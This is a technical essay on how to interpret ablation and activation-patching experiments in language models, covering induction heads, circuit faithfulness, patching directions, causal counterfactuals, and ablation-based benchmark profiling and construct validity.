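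Much of the disagreement with the earlier work comes from the choice of metric. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* measured how much additional context helps, using the difference between the model's loss on the 50th token of a text and its loss on the 500th. In models with more than 345 million parameters, ablating induction heads affected this difference more than ablating FV heads did, although the gap between the two effects was smaller in larger models.

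Such a difference controls for general damage only if the damage raises both losses equally. Suppose the losses are 3.0 and 2.6, and an ablation raises them to 3.5 and 2.9. The model is worse at both positions, yet the difference has grown from 0.4 to 0.6. Something like this happened in the original experiments, where ablating most other heads increased the score. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* explains that some tokens are predictable either from general knowledge of language or from the context. When damage weakens the model's general knowledge, the context can reduce the loss by more.

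Induction heads still contribute to a specific ability, but it is narrower than the one researchers first attributed to them. The token heads in the copying experiment are induction heads, and Llama-2-7b could not copy nonsense without them.

### A transistor for Donkey Kong

An ablation can harm exactly one behaviour even if the ablated part does not exist specifically for that behaviour. Jonas and Kording (2017) demonstrated this in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* using the MOS 6502, a processor from early home computers that engineers understand completely. They simulated the processor as it started up Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. They forced one transistor at a time to stay on, and counted the lesion as harmful if the game never drew its first frame.

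| Effect of the lesion | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
| No game fails | 1,565 |
| One game fails | 186 |
| Two games fail | 200 |
| All three games fail | 1,560 |

(These counts add up to 3,511, one more than the 3,510 transistors in the simulation, so one of them is probably off by one.)

About 80% of the harmful lesions stopped every game. A researcher who tested only Donkey Kong would have counted all of those transistors as necessary for Donkey Kong, an error that specificity controls are meant to prevent. The 186 transistors whose removal stopped only one game pass those controls. Jonas and Kording still consider it grossly misleading to call them Donkey Kong transistors or Space Invaders transistors, because they implement simple operations such as addition, and the pattern is unlikely to carry over to other games.

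Damage to a general-purpose part can produce a specific deficit. Suppose a faulty transistor makes the processor's adder wrong only for sums above 127. If Donkey Kong computes such a sum while starting up and the other two games don't, only Donkey Kong fails. A second fault might affect only certain small sums that only Space Invaders needs. The two lesions would then form a perfect double dissociation between the games, although both transistors belong to the same adder and neither is specific to a game.

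This is consistent with the earlier argument about a single resource. The two faults differ in more than severity because they affect different sums, but the games test only a sample of those sums. A double dissociation between tasks shows that the tasks place different demands on the network, but not that the network is divided into parts that match the tasks.

The lesions were also unusual because a transistor stuck on may send false signals, which is the familiar problem of choosing a replacement value. These signals could change the counts, but the transistors would be just as general-purpose without them.

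Jonas and Kording suggest that lesions would be far more meaningful if experimenters could control exactly which code the processor was running. If it only added, the faulty adder would be easy to recognise. For language models, researchers can also check whether a lesion impairs the supposed function on new tasks. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) reports such a check on sets of attention heads whose removal gives a model a chosen aphasia-like deficit. It compares the sets found by searching for the same deficit on two different tasks. The two sets shared some heads, but a set that produced the deficit on one task rarely produced it on the other. We would expect this if many of the lesions, like the faulty transistors, depend on details of the task they were found with.

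### Abilities that share their parts

Li and Subramani raise the possibility that different abilities share mechanisms, contrary to what the search for specificity assumes. Training may favour operations that many tasks can use, and this reuse could partly explain why models can handle unfamiliar tasks at all. On this view, a low specificity gap is a finding about how the network works, and the shared parts are worth studying in their own right.

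In Llama-3.2-3B, for example, the EAP-IG circuits for all six tasks share 17 components: 14 MLP blocks and three attention heads. One head directs about three quarters of its attention to the marker at the beginning of the text, almost regardless of the task. Another, head 18 of layer 15, directs about three quarters of its attention to the body of the prompt. Much of that goes to the digits in addition problems, the truth values in Boolean logic, and the names in IOI.

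This second head looks like a general mechanism for finding relevant words. If it supplies the digits for addition, it is part of the causal basis of addition, even if it also supplies the names for IOI. Low specificity is therefore evidence against the network having a dedicated mechanism for addition, but not against a particular component being causally involved in addition.

The reply does not hold for every unspecific ablation. A component may seem to serve all tasks because they all use its output, or because removing it disrupts the network so badly that nothing works. Li and Subramani used mean ablation, which helps somewhat to distinguish these cases. They replaced each ablated component's output with its average over corrupted inputs from the task under test, which kept much of what those inputs have in common, such as their format. Ablating other tasks' circuits still did about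 as much damage as ablating the task's own. This suggests that the shared parts carry information that varies from one problem to the next, although substituting an average can also disrupt the network.

Shared parts are also limited evidence of a common algorithm. Earlier researchers found that the IOI circuit in GPT-2 Medium shares 78% of its heads with the circuit for a task about coloured objects, and interpreted this as reuse of the same algorithm. That may be right, since both tasks involve finding and copying a word from the prompt. But Li and Subramani also found substantial overlap between addition and science questions. The 78% overlap would be stronger evidence if tasks with nothing obvious in common overlapped much less.

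The opposite inference, from separate parts to separate mechanisms, is no more reliable. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle, 2025) compared circuits for ten tasks in five models. Five tasks tested the form of language, such as grammar, and five tested its use, such as reasoning and factual knowledge. The circuits for form overlapped little with the circuits for use, as expected if the two had separate mechanisms, but the circuits for different form tasks also overlapped little with each other.

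Hanna and colleagues then ablated everything outside one task's circuit and tested what remained on another task. Circuits for form did better on other tasks about form than on tasks about use, and the reverse held for circuits for use. Two circuits can thus share few parts and still partly perform each other's tasks, so the tasks about form may share a mechanism even though comparing their circuits' parts suggests they don't.

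## What a necessary component does

Suppose an ablation passes every check so far. The replacement value is harmless, nothing compensates, and only one ability gets worse. The component is then necessary for that ability, but we still don't know what it does. A head could be necessary for subtraction because it selects subtraction over addition, because it passes on the digits, or because later heads need a steady signal from it to work.

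Researchers combine ablation with other tests to decide between these possibilities, which requires keeping necessity (the behaviour fails without the component) apart from four other properties:

- A component is *sufficient* if it produces the behaviour when the rest of the network is ablated or has no information about the task.
- Information is *decodable* from it if a probe, a simple classifier trained on its activations, can predict that information.
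- Its ablation is *reversible* if putting the original activation back restores the behaviour.
- Its activation *transfers* if moving it into a run on a different prompt moves the computation as well.

Imagine a computer playing chess next to an identical one running a word processor. The table compares three of the chess computer's parts:

| | Power supply | Disk with the chess program | Light that is on during chess |
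|---|---|---|---|
| Necessary | yes | yes | no |
| Sufficient | no | no | no |
| Decodable | yes, because chess uses more power | yes | yes |
| Reversible | yes | yes | nothing to reverse |
| Transfers | no | yes | no |

If we put the disk into the second computer, that computer can play chess, but swapping the power supplies changes nothing. So a part like the power supply can be necessary, decodable and reversible without containing anything about chess.

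In a network with frozen weights, restoring everything the researcher ablated recreates the intact run exactly, so the recovery is guaranteed and adds no evidence that the component is necessary. Restoration is informative only when the researcher restores part of what was ablated, such as the activations at only some token positions.

### Two directions of patching

Activation patching inserts activations recorded on one prompt into a run on another, as in the experiments that removed and restored heads in the indirect-object task. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) distinguishes two directions, noising and denoising. *Noising* inserts activations from a corrupted prompt, which doesn't produce the behaviour, into a run on a clean prompt, which does. It tests whether a component is necessary to maintain the behaviour. *Denoising* does the reverse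 and tests whether a component is sufficient to restore it.

The two directions can find different components. Suppose units A and B feed an output unit C, and all three are 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run. C computes either "A and B" or "A or B".

| Patched unit | AND, noising | AND, denoising | OR, noising | OR, denoising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | output falls to 0 | stays 0 | stays 1 | output rises to 1 |
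| B | output falls to 0 | stays 0 | stays 1 | output rises to 1 |
| C | output falls to 0 | output rises to 1 | output falls to 0 | output rises to 1 |

Noising finds all three units of the AND network but only C in the OR network, and denoising does the reverse. Running both therefore helps show how the units combine. A unit that matters under noising but not under denoising probably works only together with other units, as do the heads that detect the repeated name in the indirect-object task.

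Sufficiency under denoising doesn't show that a component produces the answer alone. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination by raising the logit of "Prize". If the corrupted prompt consists of two random words, noising identifies the head, the neuron and the embeddings of both words. Denoising one component at a time finds only the neuron, which is sufficient to restore the answer because its clean value already reflects everything the earlier components did.

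Researchers can narrow down a component's function by choosing which corrupted prompt supplies the replacement activations. If the clean prompt is "The Colosseum is in", the corrupted prompt "The Louvre is in" changes the landmark, and the Italian "Il Colosseo è dentro" changes the language. A component probably helps to identify the landmark if replacing its activations with those from the Louvre prompt affects the output but using those from the Italian prompt does not.

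A patch can also appear to restore an answer by damaging the network. The corrupted run usually gives the wrong answer a high probability, so a patch that disrupts the network tends to lower that probability and improve the logit difference. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend checking each answer's score separately.

### A stress test of attention heads

In *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, Quirke (2026) tested whether heads that pass the weaker tests also transfer, using the instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5 7B, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. The prompts covered five families of computation (arithmetic, comparing numbers, properties of numbers such as odd or even, dates, and clock times), with factual questions as a control. Each family had 25 prompts and included opposite computations, such as adding and subtracting hours.

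The study had four steps:

1. Quirke set each head to zero at every token position and measured how far the log-probability of the right answer fell. Subtracting the largest fall in any other family gave a selectivity score, and the five highest-scoring heads formed the selected set. In 13 of the 18 combinations of model and family, this set did clearly selective damage.
2. Probes tried to identify the prompt family from the selected heads' outputs. Their accuracy was between 76% and 93%.
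3. Quirke ablated the heads and restored their original outputs either at the prompt tokens only or at the answer tokens only.
4. Quirke inserted a head's activations from a source prompt into a matched target prompt that asked for the opposite computation.

If a head carried the requested operation, step 4 should make the model give the source prompt's answer. But that answer could also become more likely for other reasons. Quirke therefore repeated the patch with sources that asked for the same computation as the target, sources that had the same answer but a different computation, and random changes of matched size. Quirke also patched a prompt with its own activations to check that the procedure itself did no harm. Quirke counted a transfer as successful only if its effect was larger than the controls' and it changed which answer the model ranked first.

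Clock times in Qwen show why the controls matter. Ablating the five selected heads lowered the log-probability of the right answer by 1.875 nats for clock times and by at most 0.486 nats for any other family. Restoring the leading head's activations at the prompt tokens repaired 82% of the damage, while restoring them at the answer tokens repaired 6%. Moving this head's activations from an addition prompt to a subtraction prompt raised the log-probability of the source answer by 1.209 nats, but this doesn't show that the addition moved with them. Activations from a source prompt with the same computation as the target had a larger effect, 1.338 nats, and even impossible answers became more likely. The patch had moved general information about the source prompt, which is less surprising given that the head is in the first layer, where it can read only the embeddings of the prompt's tokens.

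The other heads that acted mainly at the prompt tokens did no better:

| Head (layer.head) | Family | Damage repaired at prompt tokens | Change in source answer (nats) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 0.0 | clock times | 82% | +1.209 | control moved more |
| Llama 0.5 | number properties | 100% | +0.001 | no effect |
| Llama 8.11 | comparison | 95% | −0.210 | wrong direction |
| Llama 6.4 | comparison | 104% | −0.015 | almost no effect |
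| Mistral 25.12 | dates | 102% | +0.001 | no effect |
| Mistral 8.1 | comparison | 95% | +0.126 | control moved about as much |

(A repair above 100% means the score ended slightly above its original value.) Two complete sets of five heads from Mistral failed as well.

These results support Quirke's main conclusion, that the other tests do not establish transfer. But the heads were often necessary only in Quirke's weak sense, that removing them reliably does damage. The stricter definition requires the behaviour to fail. Ablating Llama's head 0.5 lowered the log-probability of the right answer by 0.118 nats, which leaves that answer about 89% as probable as before. Decodability was also weak evidence, because random heads from the same layers separated the prompt families at least as well.

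Qwen's leading arithmetic head, 23.12, was less selective than it first appeared. It acted almost entirely at the answer tokens. When Quirke tested it on a larger set of prompts, ablating it made 9.2% of arithmetic answers wrong but also caused errors on up to 10% of the prompts in another family. The head seems to support the model's answer in general rather than do arithmetic.

The transfer test can also fail for heads that do help select the operation. Moving one head's activation resembles denoising, which misses the inputs of an AND network. If addition depends on three heads together, moving one of them leaves the other two with their activations for subtraction. A failed transfer is therefore evidence that the head doesn't carry the operation alone, but not that it plays no part in the selection. Moving five heads at once only partly addresses this, because Quirke chose them by how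 much damage ablating them did, and some sets mixed heads needed for reading the prompt with heads needed for the answer.

Quirke also tested whether the method could detect a transferable state. In Qwen, inserting a known function vector into a prompt that didn't specify the task raised the success rate from 27% to 80%. The same vector never succeeded when the prompt explicitly requested the opposite task, which was the harder situation the heads faced. A tiny transformer trained to add and subtract matched that situation better. In one of three training runs, it developed a compact state for the operation, and the intervention switched the operation 94% of the time, compared with 33% for the strongest random control. The other two runs never developed such a state, so the method could not be tested on them.

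The result was also negative for two-step problems such as (a + b) × c in Qwen. A probe could easily read the inner operation from a direction in the residual stream, but adding that direction never produced the other operation's answer in 32 attempts each way. The 95% confidence interval for the true rate extends to 11%. The full set of controls covered only about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and computation family, and Quirke does not claim that transferable states are absent elsewhere.

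### Average effects and single inputs

Even the claim that a component is necessary may go beyond the evidence. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, base this objection on Judea Pearl's hierarchy of causal questions, which runs from association, through the effects of interventions, to counterfactuals about a particular case. Their argument has four steps:

1. An ablation experiment reports an average effect over many prompts.
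2. Necessity is a claim about a particular input, that the output would have been different for this prompt without the component.
3. To establish such a claim, one needs a structural causal model, a set of equations for how each variable depends on the others, and patching does not supply one.
4. Even a necessary component need not be *the* mechanism, because showing that one mechanism exists does not rule out others.

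In symbols, the experiment establishes that

E[p(y | do(h = h̃), x)] ≠ E[p(y | x)], averaged over inputs x,

whereas necessity for a particular input x₀ requires that

y(x₀) with h ablated ≠ y(x₀).

The average effect of an ablation on the margin in favour of the right answer doesn't determine how many answers change. Suppose that margin is 3 on every prompt. Ablating one head lowers it by 0.5 on every prompt, while ablating another lowers it by 5 on only one prompt in ten. Both ablations lower the margin by 0.5 on average, but the first changes no answers and the second changes a tenth of them.

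The third step is much less convincing. Pearl's method for answering a counterfactual question is to infer the hidden circumstances of the case, change the variable of interest, and work out the consequences with those circumstances held fixed. This is difficult in medicine because nobody can treat a patient and observe the same patient untreated under identical conditions. A network has no hidden circumstances. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) notes that the output is deterministic once the input and the intervention are fixed.

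A researcher can run a network on an input, run it again on the same input with one component changed, and compare the results. Joshi and colleagues ask what a model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" would have output if its fifth layer had held the activations from "The Colosseum is in". Pearl's three steps for answering such a question are to infer the unobserved conditions, make the change, and calculate the consequences. Joshi and colleagues say that patching makes the change but lacks the causal model needed for the other two steps. But the input is known, so there is nothing to infer, and the frozen network can calculate the consequences. *The Tangled Web They Weave* (2026) describes ablations that carry out all three steps by changing the input and running it through the unchanged network. If a model samples its words at random, researchers can compare logits or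 reuse the same random numbers.

Reruns do not fully resolve the objection. The researcher still has to choose the replacement value and decide whether to let backups respond, and a head can be necessary under one choice but not another. A claim that a direction represents honesty needs evidence linking the direction to honesty, which the network's equations do not provide. A rerun on one input also does not show what would happen on other inputs.

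For claims about other inputs, the problem becomes one of sampling. Score each input 1 if the ablation changes the answer and 0 if it doesn't. The average is then the share of inputs on which the component is necessary, so an average can answer the question if the researcher chooses the right quantity. Asiaee uses a standard bound for scores between 0 and 1, according to which estimating an average to within ε with confidence 1 − δ takes at most

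n = ln(2/δ) ÷ (2ε²)

independent tests. For an error of at most 5 percentage points with 95% confidence, this gives 738 tests. The bound assumes that researchers fix the number in advance, and it does not hold if they keep checking and stop when the result looks good.

The fourth step still holds in full, because a rerun with one component changed cannot rule out that another component could produce the same behaviour. This affects how to interpret a survey by Joshi and colleagues, which used language models as annotators. Of 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers, between 47% and 54% used language that could imply more than the method supports, depending on how one treats conventional phrases. But the survey puts claims about single inputs in the same top category as claims of uniqueness, and reruns can settle only the claims about single inputs.

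### Ablating everything outside a circuit

The faithfulness test, which ablates everything outside a circuit, checks whether the circuit is sufficient. Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, distinguish faithfulness from completeness. A circuit is *complete* if ablating it does as much damage as ablating all the components under consideration. The AND and OR networks separate the two properties, with the output unit left in place:

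| Proposed circuit | OR, rest ablated | OR, circuit ablated | AND, rest ablated | AND, circuit ablated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A and B | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

In the OR network, A alone is a faithful circuit because it can do the task without B, but it is incomplete because B can also do the task without A. The same is true of B, so the network has two faithful circuits that share no units, and neither is the only mechanism. If B is a dormant backup, it still passes the faithfulness test, because ablating A activates it. A faithful circuit can therefore omit every backup, or even consist entirely of backups that contribute nothing in the intact network.

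Yao and colleagues' circuit shows both the strength and the limits of such evidence. It consists of 18 neurons and one attention head in Pythia-1B and covers subject–verb agreement, such as continuing "The key to the cabinet" with "is" and "The keys to the cabinet" with "are". Some neurons respond to plural subjects, the head carries this information to the end of the phrase, and the remaining neurons affect the choice of verb.

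The measure G is the log-probability of the verb that fits the sentence minus that of the other verb. It averages 3.48 in the intact network. Replacing the circuit's activations with their means lowers it to 0.76:

necessity = (3.48 − 0.76) ÷ 3.48 = 78%.

To test sufficiency, Yao and colleagues left the rest of the network running and gave the circuit its activations from the partner sentence, which differs only in the number of the subject. A complete switch of verb would change G from 3.48 to −3.48. The actual result was −2.29:

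sufficiency = (3.48 + 2.29) ÷ (3.48 + 3.48) = 83%.

This transfer also succeeded. Activations from one type of sentence could control the verb in another, although those from the simplest sentences worked poorly and the circuit failed when an adverb followed the subject phrase. The results may differ from those for Quirke's heads because the researchers tried to transfer different kinds of information. A noun's number is a single piece of information, and one direction in the head's output accounts for nearly all of the head's effect, whereas a request to subtract may depend on many components.

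Despite these scores, Yao and colleagues do not consider the circuit the complete mechanism, because a second head and some neurons at the preposition also carry information about number. They left the first MLP block at the subject's position out of the comparison because ablating it damages the network generally. However, that block may construct the number information.

The same model can also perform the task in other ways. After about 2,000 of 143,000 training steps, Pythia-1B already got 99% of its sentence pairs right, relying mainly on two other heads. By step 18,000 the head in the final circuit had become the most important, although performance had stayed broadly stable. Yao and colleagues also followed ten training runs of the smaller Pythia-410M, and in every run the set of three leading heads changed between step 2,000 and the end.

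## From a fall in a benchmark score to the ability it measures

The last of the argument's five premises is that a lower score means less of the ability. Suppose a researcher sets some of a model's weights to zero and its accuracy falls on a mathematics benchmark, a fixed set of questions with a rule for scoring the answers. The drop means the model has become worse at mathematics only if mathematical ability produced the score. Psychologists have the same problem with intelligence tests and call it the problem of validity.

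### Validity as a causal claim

*The Concept of Validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004) defines a test as valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the test scores. A mercury thermometer meets both conditions, because temperature exists and changes in it make the mercury expand or shrink.

Larroulet Philippi (2021) points out in *Valid for What?* that the definition does not specify how strong the causal link must be. If every difference in intelligence had to change the score, and nothing else could, no intelligence test would be valid, because motivation and mood also affect scores. If any effect were enough, however small, a survey of leisure travel would be a valid intelligence test wherever intelligence slightly raises income and higher income leads to more travel. Larroulet Philippi concludes that validity depends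 on what people want to use the measurement for. An ablation effect alone supports little for the same reason that the weaker standard admits the travel survey. A component whose removal lowers a maths score is a cause of that score, but air pollution on the day of an exam also affects pupils' scores.

Another of Larroulet Philippi's examples is a standard depression questionnaire that includes questions about sleep. It may be good enough to compare rates of depression in two regions. But a sleeping pill that has no effect on depression would improve the score, so researchers running a drug trial could mistake the pill for an antidepressant. An ablation can mislead researchers in the same way if it changes something else the benchmark score depends on without affecting the ability.

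An ablation supports the claim that a benchmark measures an ability only if it reduced the ability and that reduction lowered the score. The experiment records only the ablation and the score, so researchers need other tests to show that a loss of ability connects the two. If the ablated weights are used for addition, accuracy should also fall when the sums are spelled out in words, or when the model writes its answer instead of choosing from four options. Accuracy should not fall on multiple-choice history questions, which have the same format but don't require addition. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) describes a similar standard for ordinary benchmarks, whose scores should correlate with tests of similar phenomena and only with those. Scores that fall in the expected pattern after an intervention are stronger evidence than a correlation.

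Even this pattern would only describe differences within one model, but people mostly use benchmarks to compare models. If the answers were in one model's training data, it may outscore another model because it memorized them, even if ablating the weights for addition lowers both models' scores.

The reasoning can also be circular, because researchers need a test to find the components they ablate. Suppose they select the weights that matter most for a set of four-option logic questions, and ablating these weights lowers accuracy on more questions of the same kind. The selection made this result very likely. The weights may carry out logical steps, or they may match answers to option letters, which both sets of questions require. If the researchers then use these "logic weights" to check whether a different benchmark measures logic, their conclusion depends on the unproven assumption that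 the first set measures logic.

### Benchmark Profiling

*Benchmark Profiling* (Kim, Shim and colleagues, 2025) uses ablation to find out which abilities ten popular benchmarks draw on. Its list of ten abilities comes from Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a widely used model of how human cognitive abilities relate. Seven are kinds of reasoning (analogical, commonsense and causal, deductive, inductive, quantitative, spatial, and temporal). The other three are recalling stored facts, recalling details from a passage, and understanding how the people or things in a passage are related.

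OpenAI's o4-mini wrote 2,000 four-option multiple-choice questions for each ability. In one inductive reasoning question, the task is to find the next letter in the sequence A, C, E, G. Ten volunteers then labelled a sample of the questions with the ability each question seemed to require. They chose the intended label 92.2% of the time, and the rate for individual abilities ranged from 74% to 100%.

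The next step was to find the weights for each ability. For every weight θ, Kim and colleagues calculated

importance = |∂L/∂θ × θ|,

where L is the model's loss on that ability's questions. The product estimates how much the loss would change if the weight became zero, assuming that the loss changes in a straight line. Because the formula takes the absolute value, a weight also ranks highly if removing it would reduce the loss. They obtained the gradients by fine-tuning the model on the questions, and discarded the fine-tuned version afterwards.

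They then set the top 1.024% of the weights in the MLP blocks to zero, which they considered the smallest share with a clear, ability-specific effect. When they included attention weights in the ranking, the model's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, fell from 77% to about 10%, and its text became incoherent. With MLP weights alone, accuracy stayed at about 74%.

Finally, they ran the intact model and its ten ablated versions on every benchmark and calculated an Ability Impact Score:

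AIS = (intact accuracy − ablated accuracy) ÷ (intact accuracy − accuracy of guessing)

If ablation lowers accuracy on four-option questions from 75% to 65%, the AIS is 10 ÷ 50, or 0.2, because the intact model scored 50 points above the 25% expected from guessing. A score of 1 means the ablated model does no better than guessing, and a negative score means ablation improved accuracy. Dividing by the lead over guessing magnifies small changes on hard benchmarks. If the intact model gets only 30% right, losing one point also gives an AIS of 0.2.

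The main results are for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The averages below are over the ten ablations.

| Benchmark | Task | Lowest AIS | Average AIS | Highest AIS (ability ablated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LogiQA | choose an answer | −0.010 | 0.013 | 0.033 (commonsense, temporal) |
| WinoGrande | choose an answer | −0.002 | 0.014 | 0.034 (inductive) |
| ARC-Challenge | choose an answer | 0.008 | 0.021 | 0.040 (analogical) |
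| HellaSwag | choose an answer | 0.024 | 0.032 | 0.041 (inductive) |
| CommonsenseQA | choose an answer | 0.026 | 0.042 | 0.064 (inductive) |
| BIG-Bench Logical Deduction | choose an answer | 0.011 | 0.045 | 0.069 (quantitative) |
| GSM8K | write a solution | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.091 (stored facts) |
| NQ-Open | write a short answer | 0.019 | 0.070 | 0.094 (spatial) |
| MBPP | write a program | 0.092 | 0.113 | 0.132 (inductive) |
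| HumanEval | write a program | 0.047 | 0.193 | 0.328 (relationships) |

Kim and colleagues draw four conclusions. First, benchmarks combine several abilities, whatever their label. On GSM8K, ablating quantitative reasoning did less damage than ablating five of the other nine abilities. Second, benchmarks with similar labels can depend on different abilities. CommonsenseQA and NQ-Open both count as tests of knowledge, but ablating inductive reasoning did the most damage on CommonsenseQA and the least on NQ-Open. Third, programming draws on a broad mix of abilities. Fourth, an irrelevant ability can lower a score, since ablating stored facts, quantitative reasoning or relationships improved the LogiQA score.

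The last conclusion has little support. Kim and colleagues report gains of one to two percentage points on LogiQA, but the lowest score in their results is −0.0098. Even if the intact model had answered every LogiQA question correctly, that score would mean a gain of only 0.7 points. The gains on WinoGrande are below a tenth of a point.

Other figures are inconsistent. For two of the ablations, Kim and colleagues give the raw accuracies on GSM8K and NQ-Open, so a reader can recalculate the AIS. For the recall of details from a passage, their formula gives 0.05 on GSM8K and 0.33 on NQ-Open, but they report 0.07 and 0.09. Small differences in the table are therefore not worth interpreting.

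### What the impact scores depend on

The scores depend much more on the benchmark than on the ability the ablation targeted. The average AIS ranges from 0.013 to 0.193 across benchmarks, but only from 0.048 to 0.073 across abilities. If the ablations had removed ten different abilities, we would expect the scores to depend heavily on which one was missing. On MBPP, all ten ablations did similar damage. Kim and colleagues take this as evidence that programming needs nearly every ability, but we would also expect this if each ablation damaged the model generally and programming were easy to disrupt.

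They do not report the controls that could separate these explanations, such as ablating equally many random MLP weights, or how the ablated models did on the diagnostic questions. We therefore don't know whether removing the "deductive" weights harmed deduction more than anything else, or harmed it at all. The volunteers' labels cannot settle this, because they only show what people think a question requires, and a model may answer it in some other way.

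The experiment also doesn't check for compensation, so the ablated part may contribute to the ability even when its score is near zero. On the science questions of ARC-Challenge, for example, ablating stored facts gave an AIS of only 0.008. It is more plausible that the model stores these facts redundantly, or across many more weights, than that it hardly needs them.

Kim and colleagues repeated the analysis on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct. They rescaled each benchmark's ten scores to run from 0 to 1 and compared the models' profiles with a measure that is 1 for identical profiles and 0 for profiles with no overlap. The average similarity was 0.64, and they interpret anything above 0.5 as broad agreement. But two sets of ten numbers drawn uniformly at random and rescaled the same way have an average similarity of roughly 0.77 on this measure. The 0.64 is therefore weak evidence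 that the three models use the same abilities.

The study still makes a reasonable case that a benchmark's label is a poor guide to what the benchmark requires, but it doesn't establish what each one does require.

### How scoring rules distort the damage

All four benchmarks where the model writes its own answer have a higher average AIS than any of the six where it chooses one. This could reflect the abilities involved, but differences in how benchmarks score behaviour can also produce large gaps when the underlying damage is the same.

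One reason is that accuracy has a threshold. Suppose the correct answer leads by 3, 1 and 0.4 logits on three questions, and an ablation lowers each margin by 0.5. The new margins are 2.5, 0.5 and −0.1, so only the third answer changes, and accuracy falls from 100% to 67%.

If an ablation lowers every margin by d, accuracy falls by the share of questions whose margin was between 0 and d. Suppose that 2% of the questions in one benchmark have a margin between 0 and 0.5, and 30% in another. An ablation that lowers every margin by 0.5 then lowers accuracy by 2 points on the first and 30 points on the second. Accuracy falls further on the second because it contains more questions that the model was barely getting right, but a researcher could easily conclude that it depends far more on the ablated weights.

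Long answers create a second distortion, because errors accumulate. Suppose a task requires a number of steps and a single error at any step ruins the result. If each step succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then n steps succeed with probability pⁿ. Here an ablation raises the error rate per step from 0.1% to 1%:

| Steps | Success when intact | Success after ablation |
|---|---|---|
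| 1 | 99.9% | 99.0% |
| 10 | 99.0% | 90.4% |
| 50 | 95.1% | 60.5% |
| 200 | 81.9% | 13.4% |

The ablation makes every step slightly less reliable, regardless of content. The damage is barely noticeable on single-step questions, but the success rate on a 200-step proof falls from 82% to 13%. If the short questions test factual knowledge and the long ones test reasoning, the ablation appears to have removed reasoning and spared knowledge.

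Real models can sometimes correct their errors, so success falls more slowly. To check for this distortion, researchers can compare the reasoning task with an equally long task that needs no reasoning, such as copying text. They can also give the model the correct result of each step and test whether it gets the next step right.

A single error can decide the score, as in one answer that Kim and colleagues print from an ablated model. A woman works eight hours a day and walks for five minutes in every hour, and the model has to find how long she walks in five days. The intact model correctly answers 200 minutes. The ablated model converts eight hours to 480 minutes, multiplies by 5 for the walks and by 5 for the days, and answers 12,000. Each multiplication is correct, but the model has counted five minutes of walking for every minute of work instead of every hour. GSM8K scores only the final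 number, so this answer gets zero, just as a wrong answer from a model that can no longer multiply would.

### Correlations in place of causes

Some philosophers doubt that the causal account can be used for language models. Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, argues that it requires more than interpretability can now deliver. The attribute must exist inside the model, and it is unclear what it would mean for a model to reason and not merely behave as if it did. Researchers have found internal mechanisms that a defender could cite, but most are for narrow tasks, such as recalling facts about Paris or adding numbers.

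Freiesleben considers and rejects two ways to avoid this problem. The first is to stop attributing capabilities to models until the mechanisms are known. He thinks this is too restrictive, because people find talk of capabilities useful for describing and predicting what models do. The second is to treat a capability as nothing more than the behaviour. He rejects this because a model's behaviour on one test does not cause its behaviour on another, so the account would no longer be causal.

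Freiesleben also considers an approach developed by Samuel Messick and Michael Kane, who ask whether the evidence justifies a particular interpretation or use of a score. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) recommends Kane's version for machine learning. Freiesleben objects that it offers little help in working out what a term like "reasoning" means.

His own proposal is based on the *nomological network*, which Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl introduced in 1955. The network is a web of lawful relations among abilities and the tests that measure them, and an ability's place in the web defines it. For reasoning, a researcher would start from a theory such as Cattell–Horn–Carroll, design a benchmark for each of the narrow tasks that make up reasoning, and check the scores of many models against the theory. Reasoning scores should rise with scores for working memory, for example, and be unrelated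 to scores for emotional intelligence. If the scores don't fit the theory, either the benchmarks or the theory must change.

Realists reply that a pattern of correlations doesn't single out one attribute. Freiesleben himself quotes the objection of Borsboom and colleagues that "correlations are not enough, no matter what their size". *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) reports that standard statistical methods for extracting abilities from a table of benchmark scores often recover a proxy for model size. Larger models do better on almost everything, so two benchmarks can correlate strongly without measuring the same ability. Kearns obtained better predictions on new benchmarks with a statistical model that separates size from capabilities.

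Freiesleben concedes that correlations don't meet causal standards. He replies that any causal structure would produce systematic correlations, so agreement with his network of correlations is at least a necessary condition. But the network he starts from describes humans. A language model could have a real mechanism for reasoning that relates to its working memory differently than human reasoning does, and it would fail the test.

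Ablation can help here because it compares a model with a damaged copy that has the same size and training data. If an ablation lowers scores on every arithmetic test and leaves other scores unchanged, neither size nor training data can explain the pattern. A nomological network predicts which scores should fall together, so the two approaches complement each other. The ablation still needs the usual controls for general damage.

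The case for realism is stronger for some abilities than for others. For subject–verb agreement in Pythia-1B, researchers have found a small circuit that largely controls the verb. Nobody has found anything comparable for reasoning, so Freiesleben's scepticism is justified there.

### Interpretation as a form of evaluation

Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) are more optimistic about what internal evidence could add. Two models can get the same benchmark score even though one uses a sound method and the other a shortcut that will fail on new inputs. In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee and colleagues argue that an interpretation of a model's internals can count as an evaluation if it is falsifiable, reproducible, and able to predict behaviour on new inputs.

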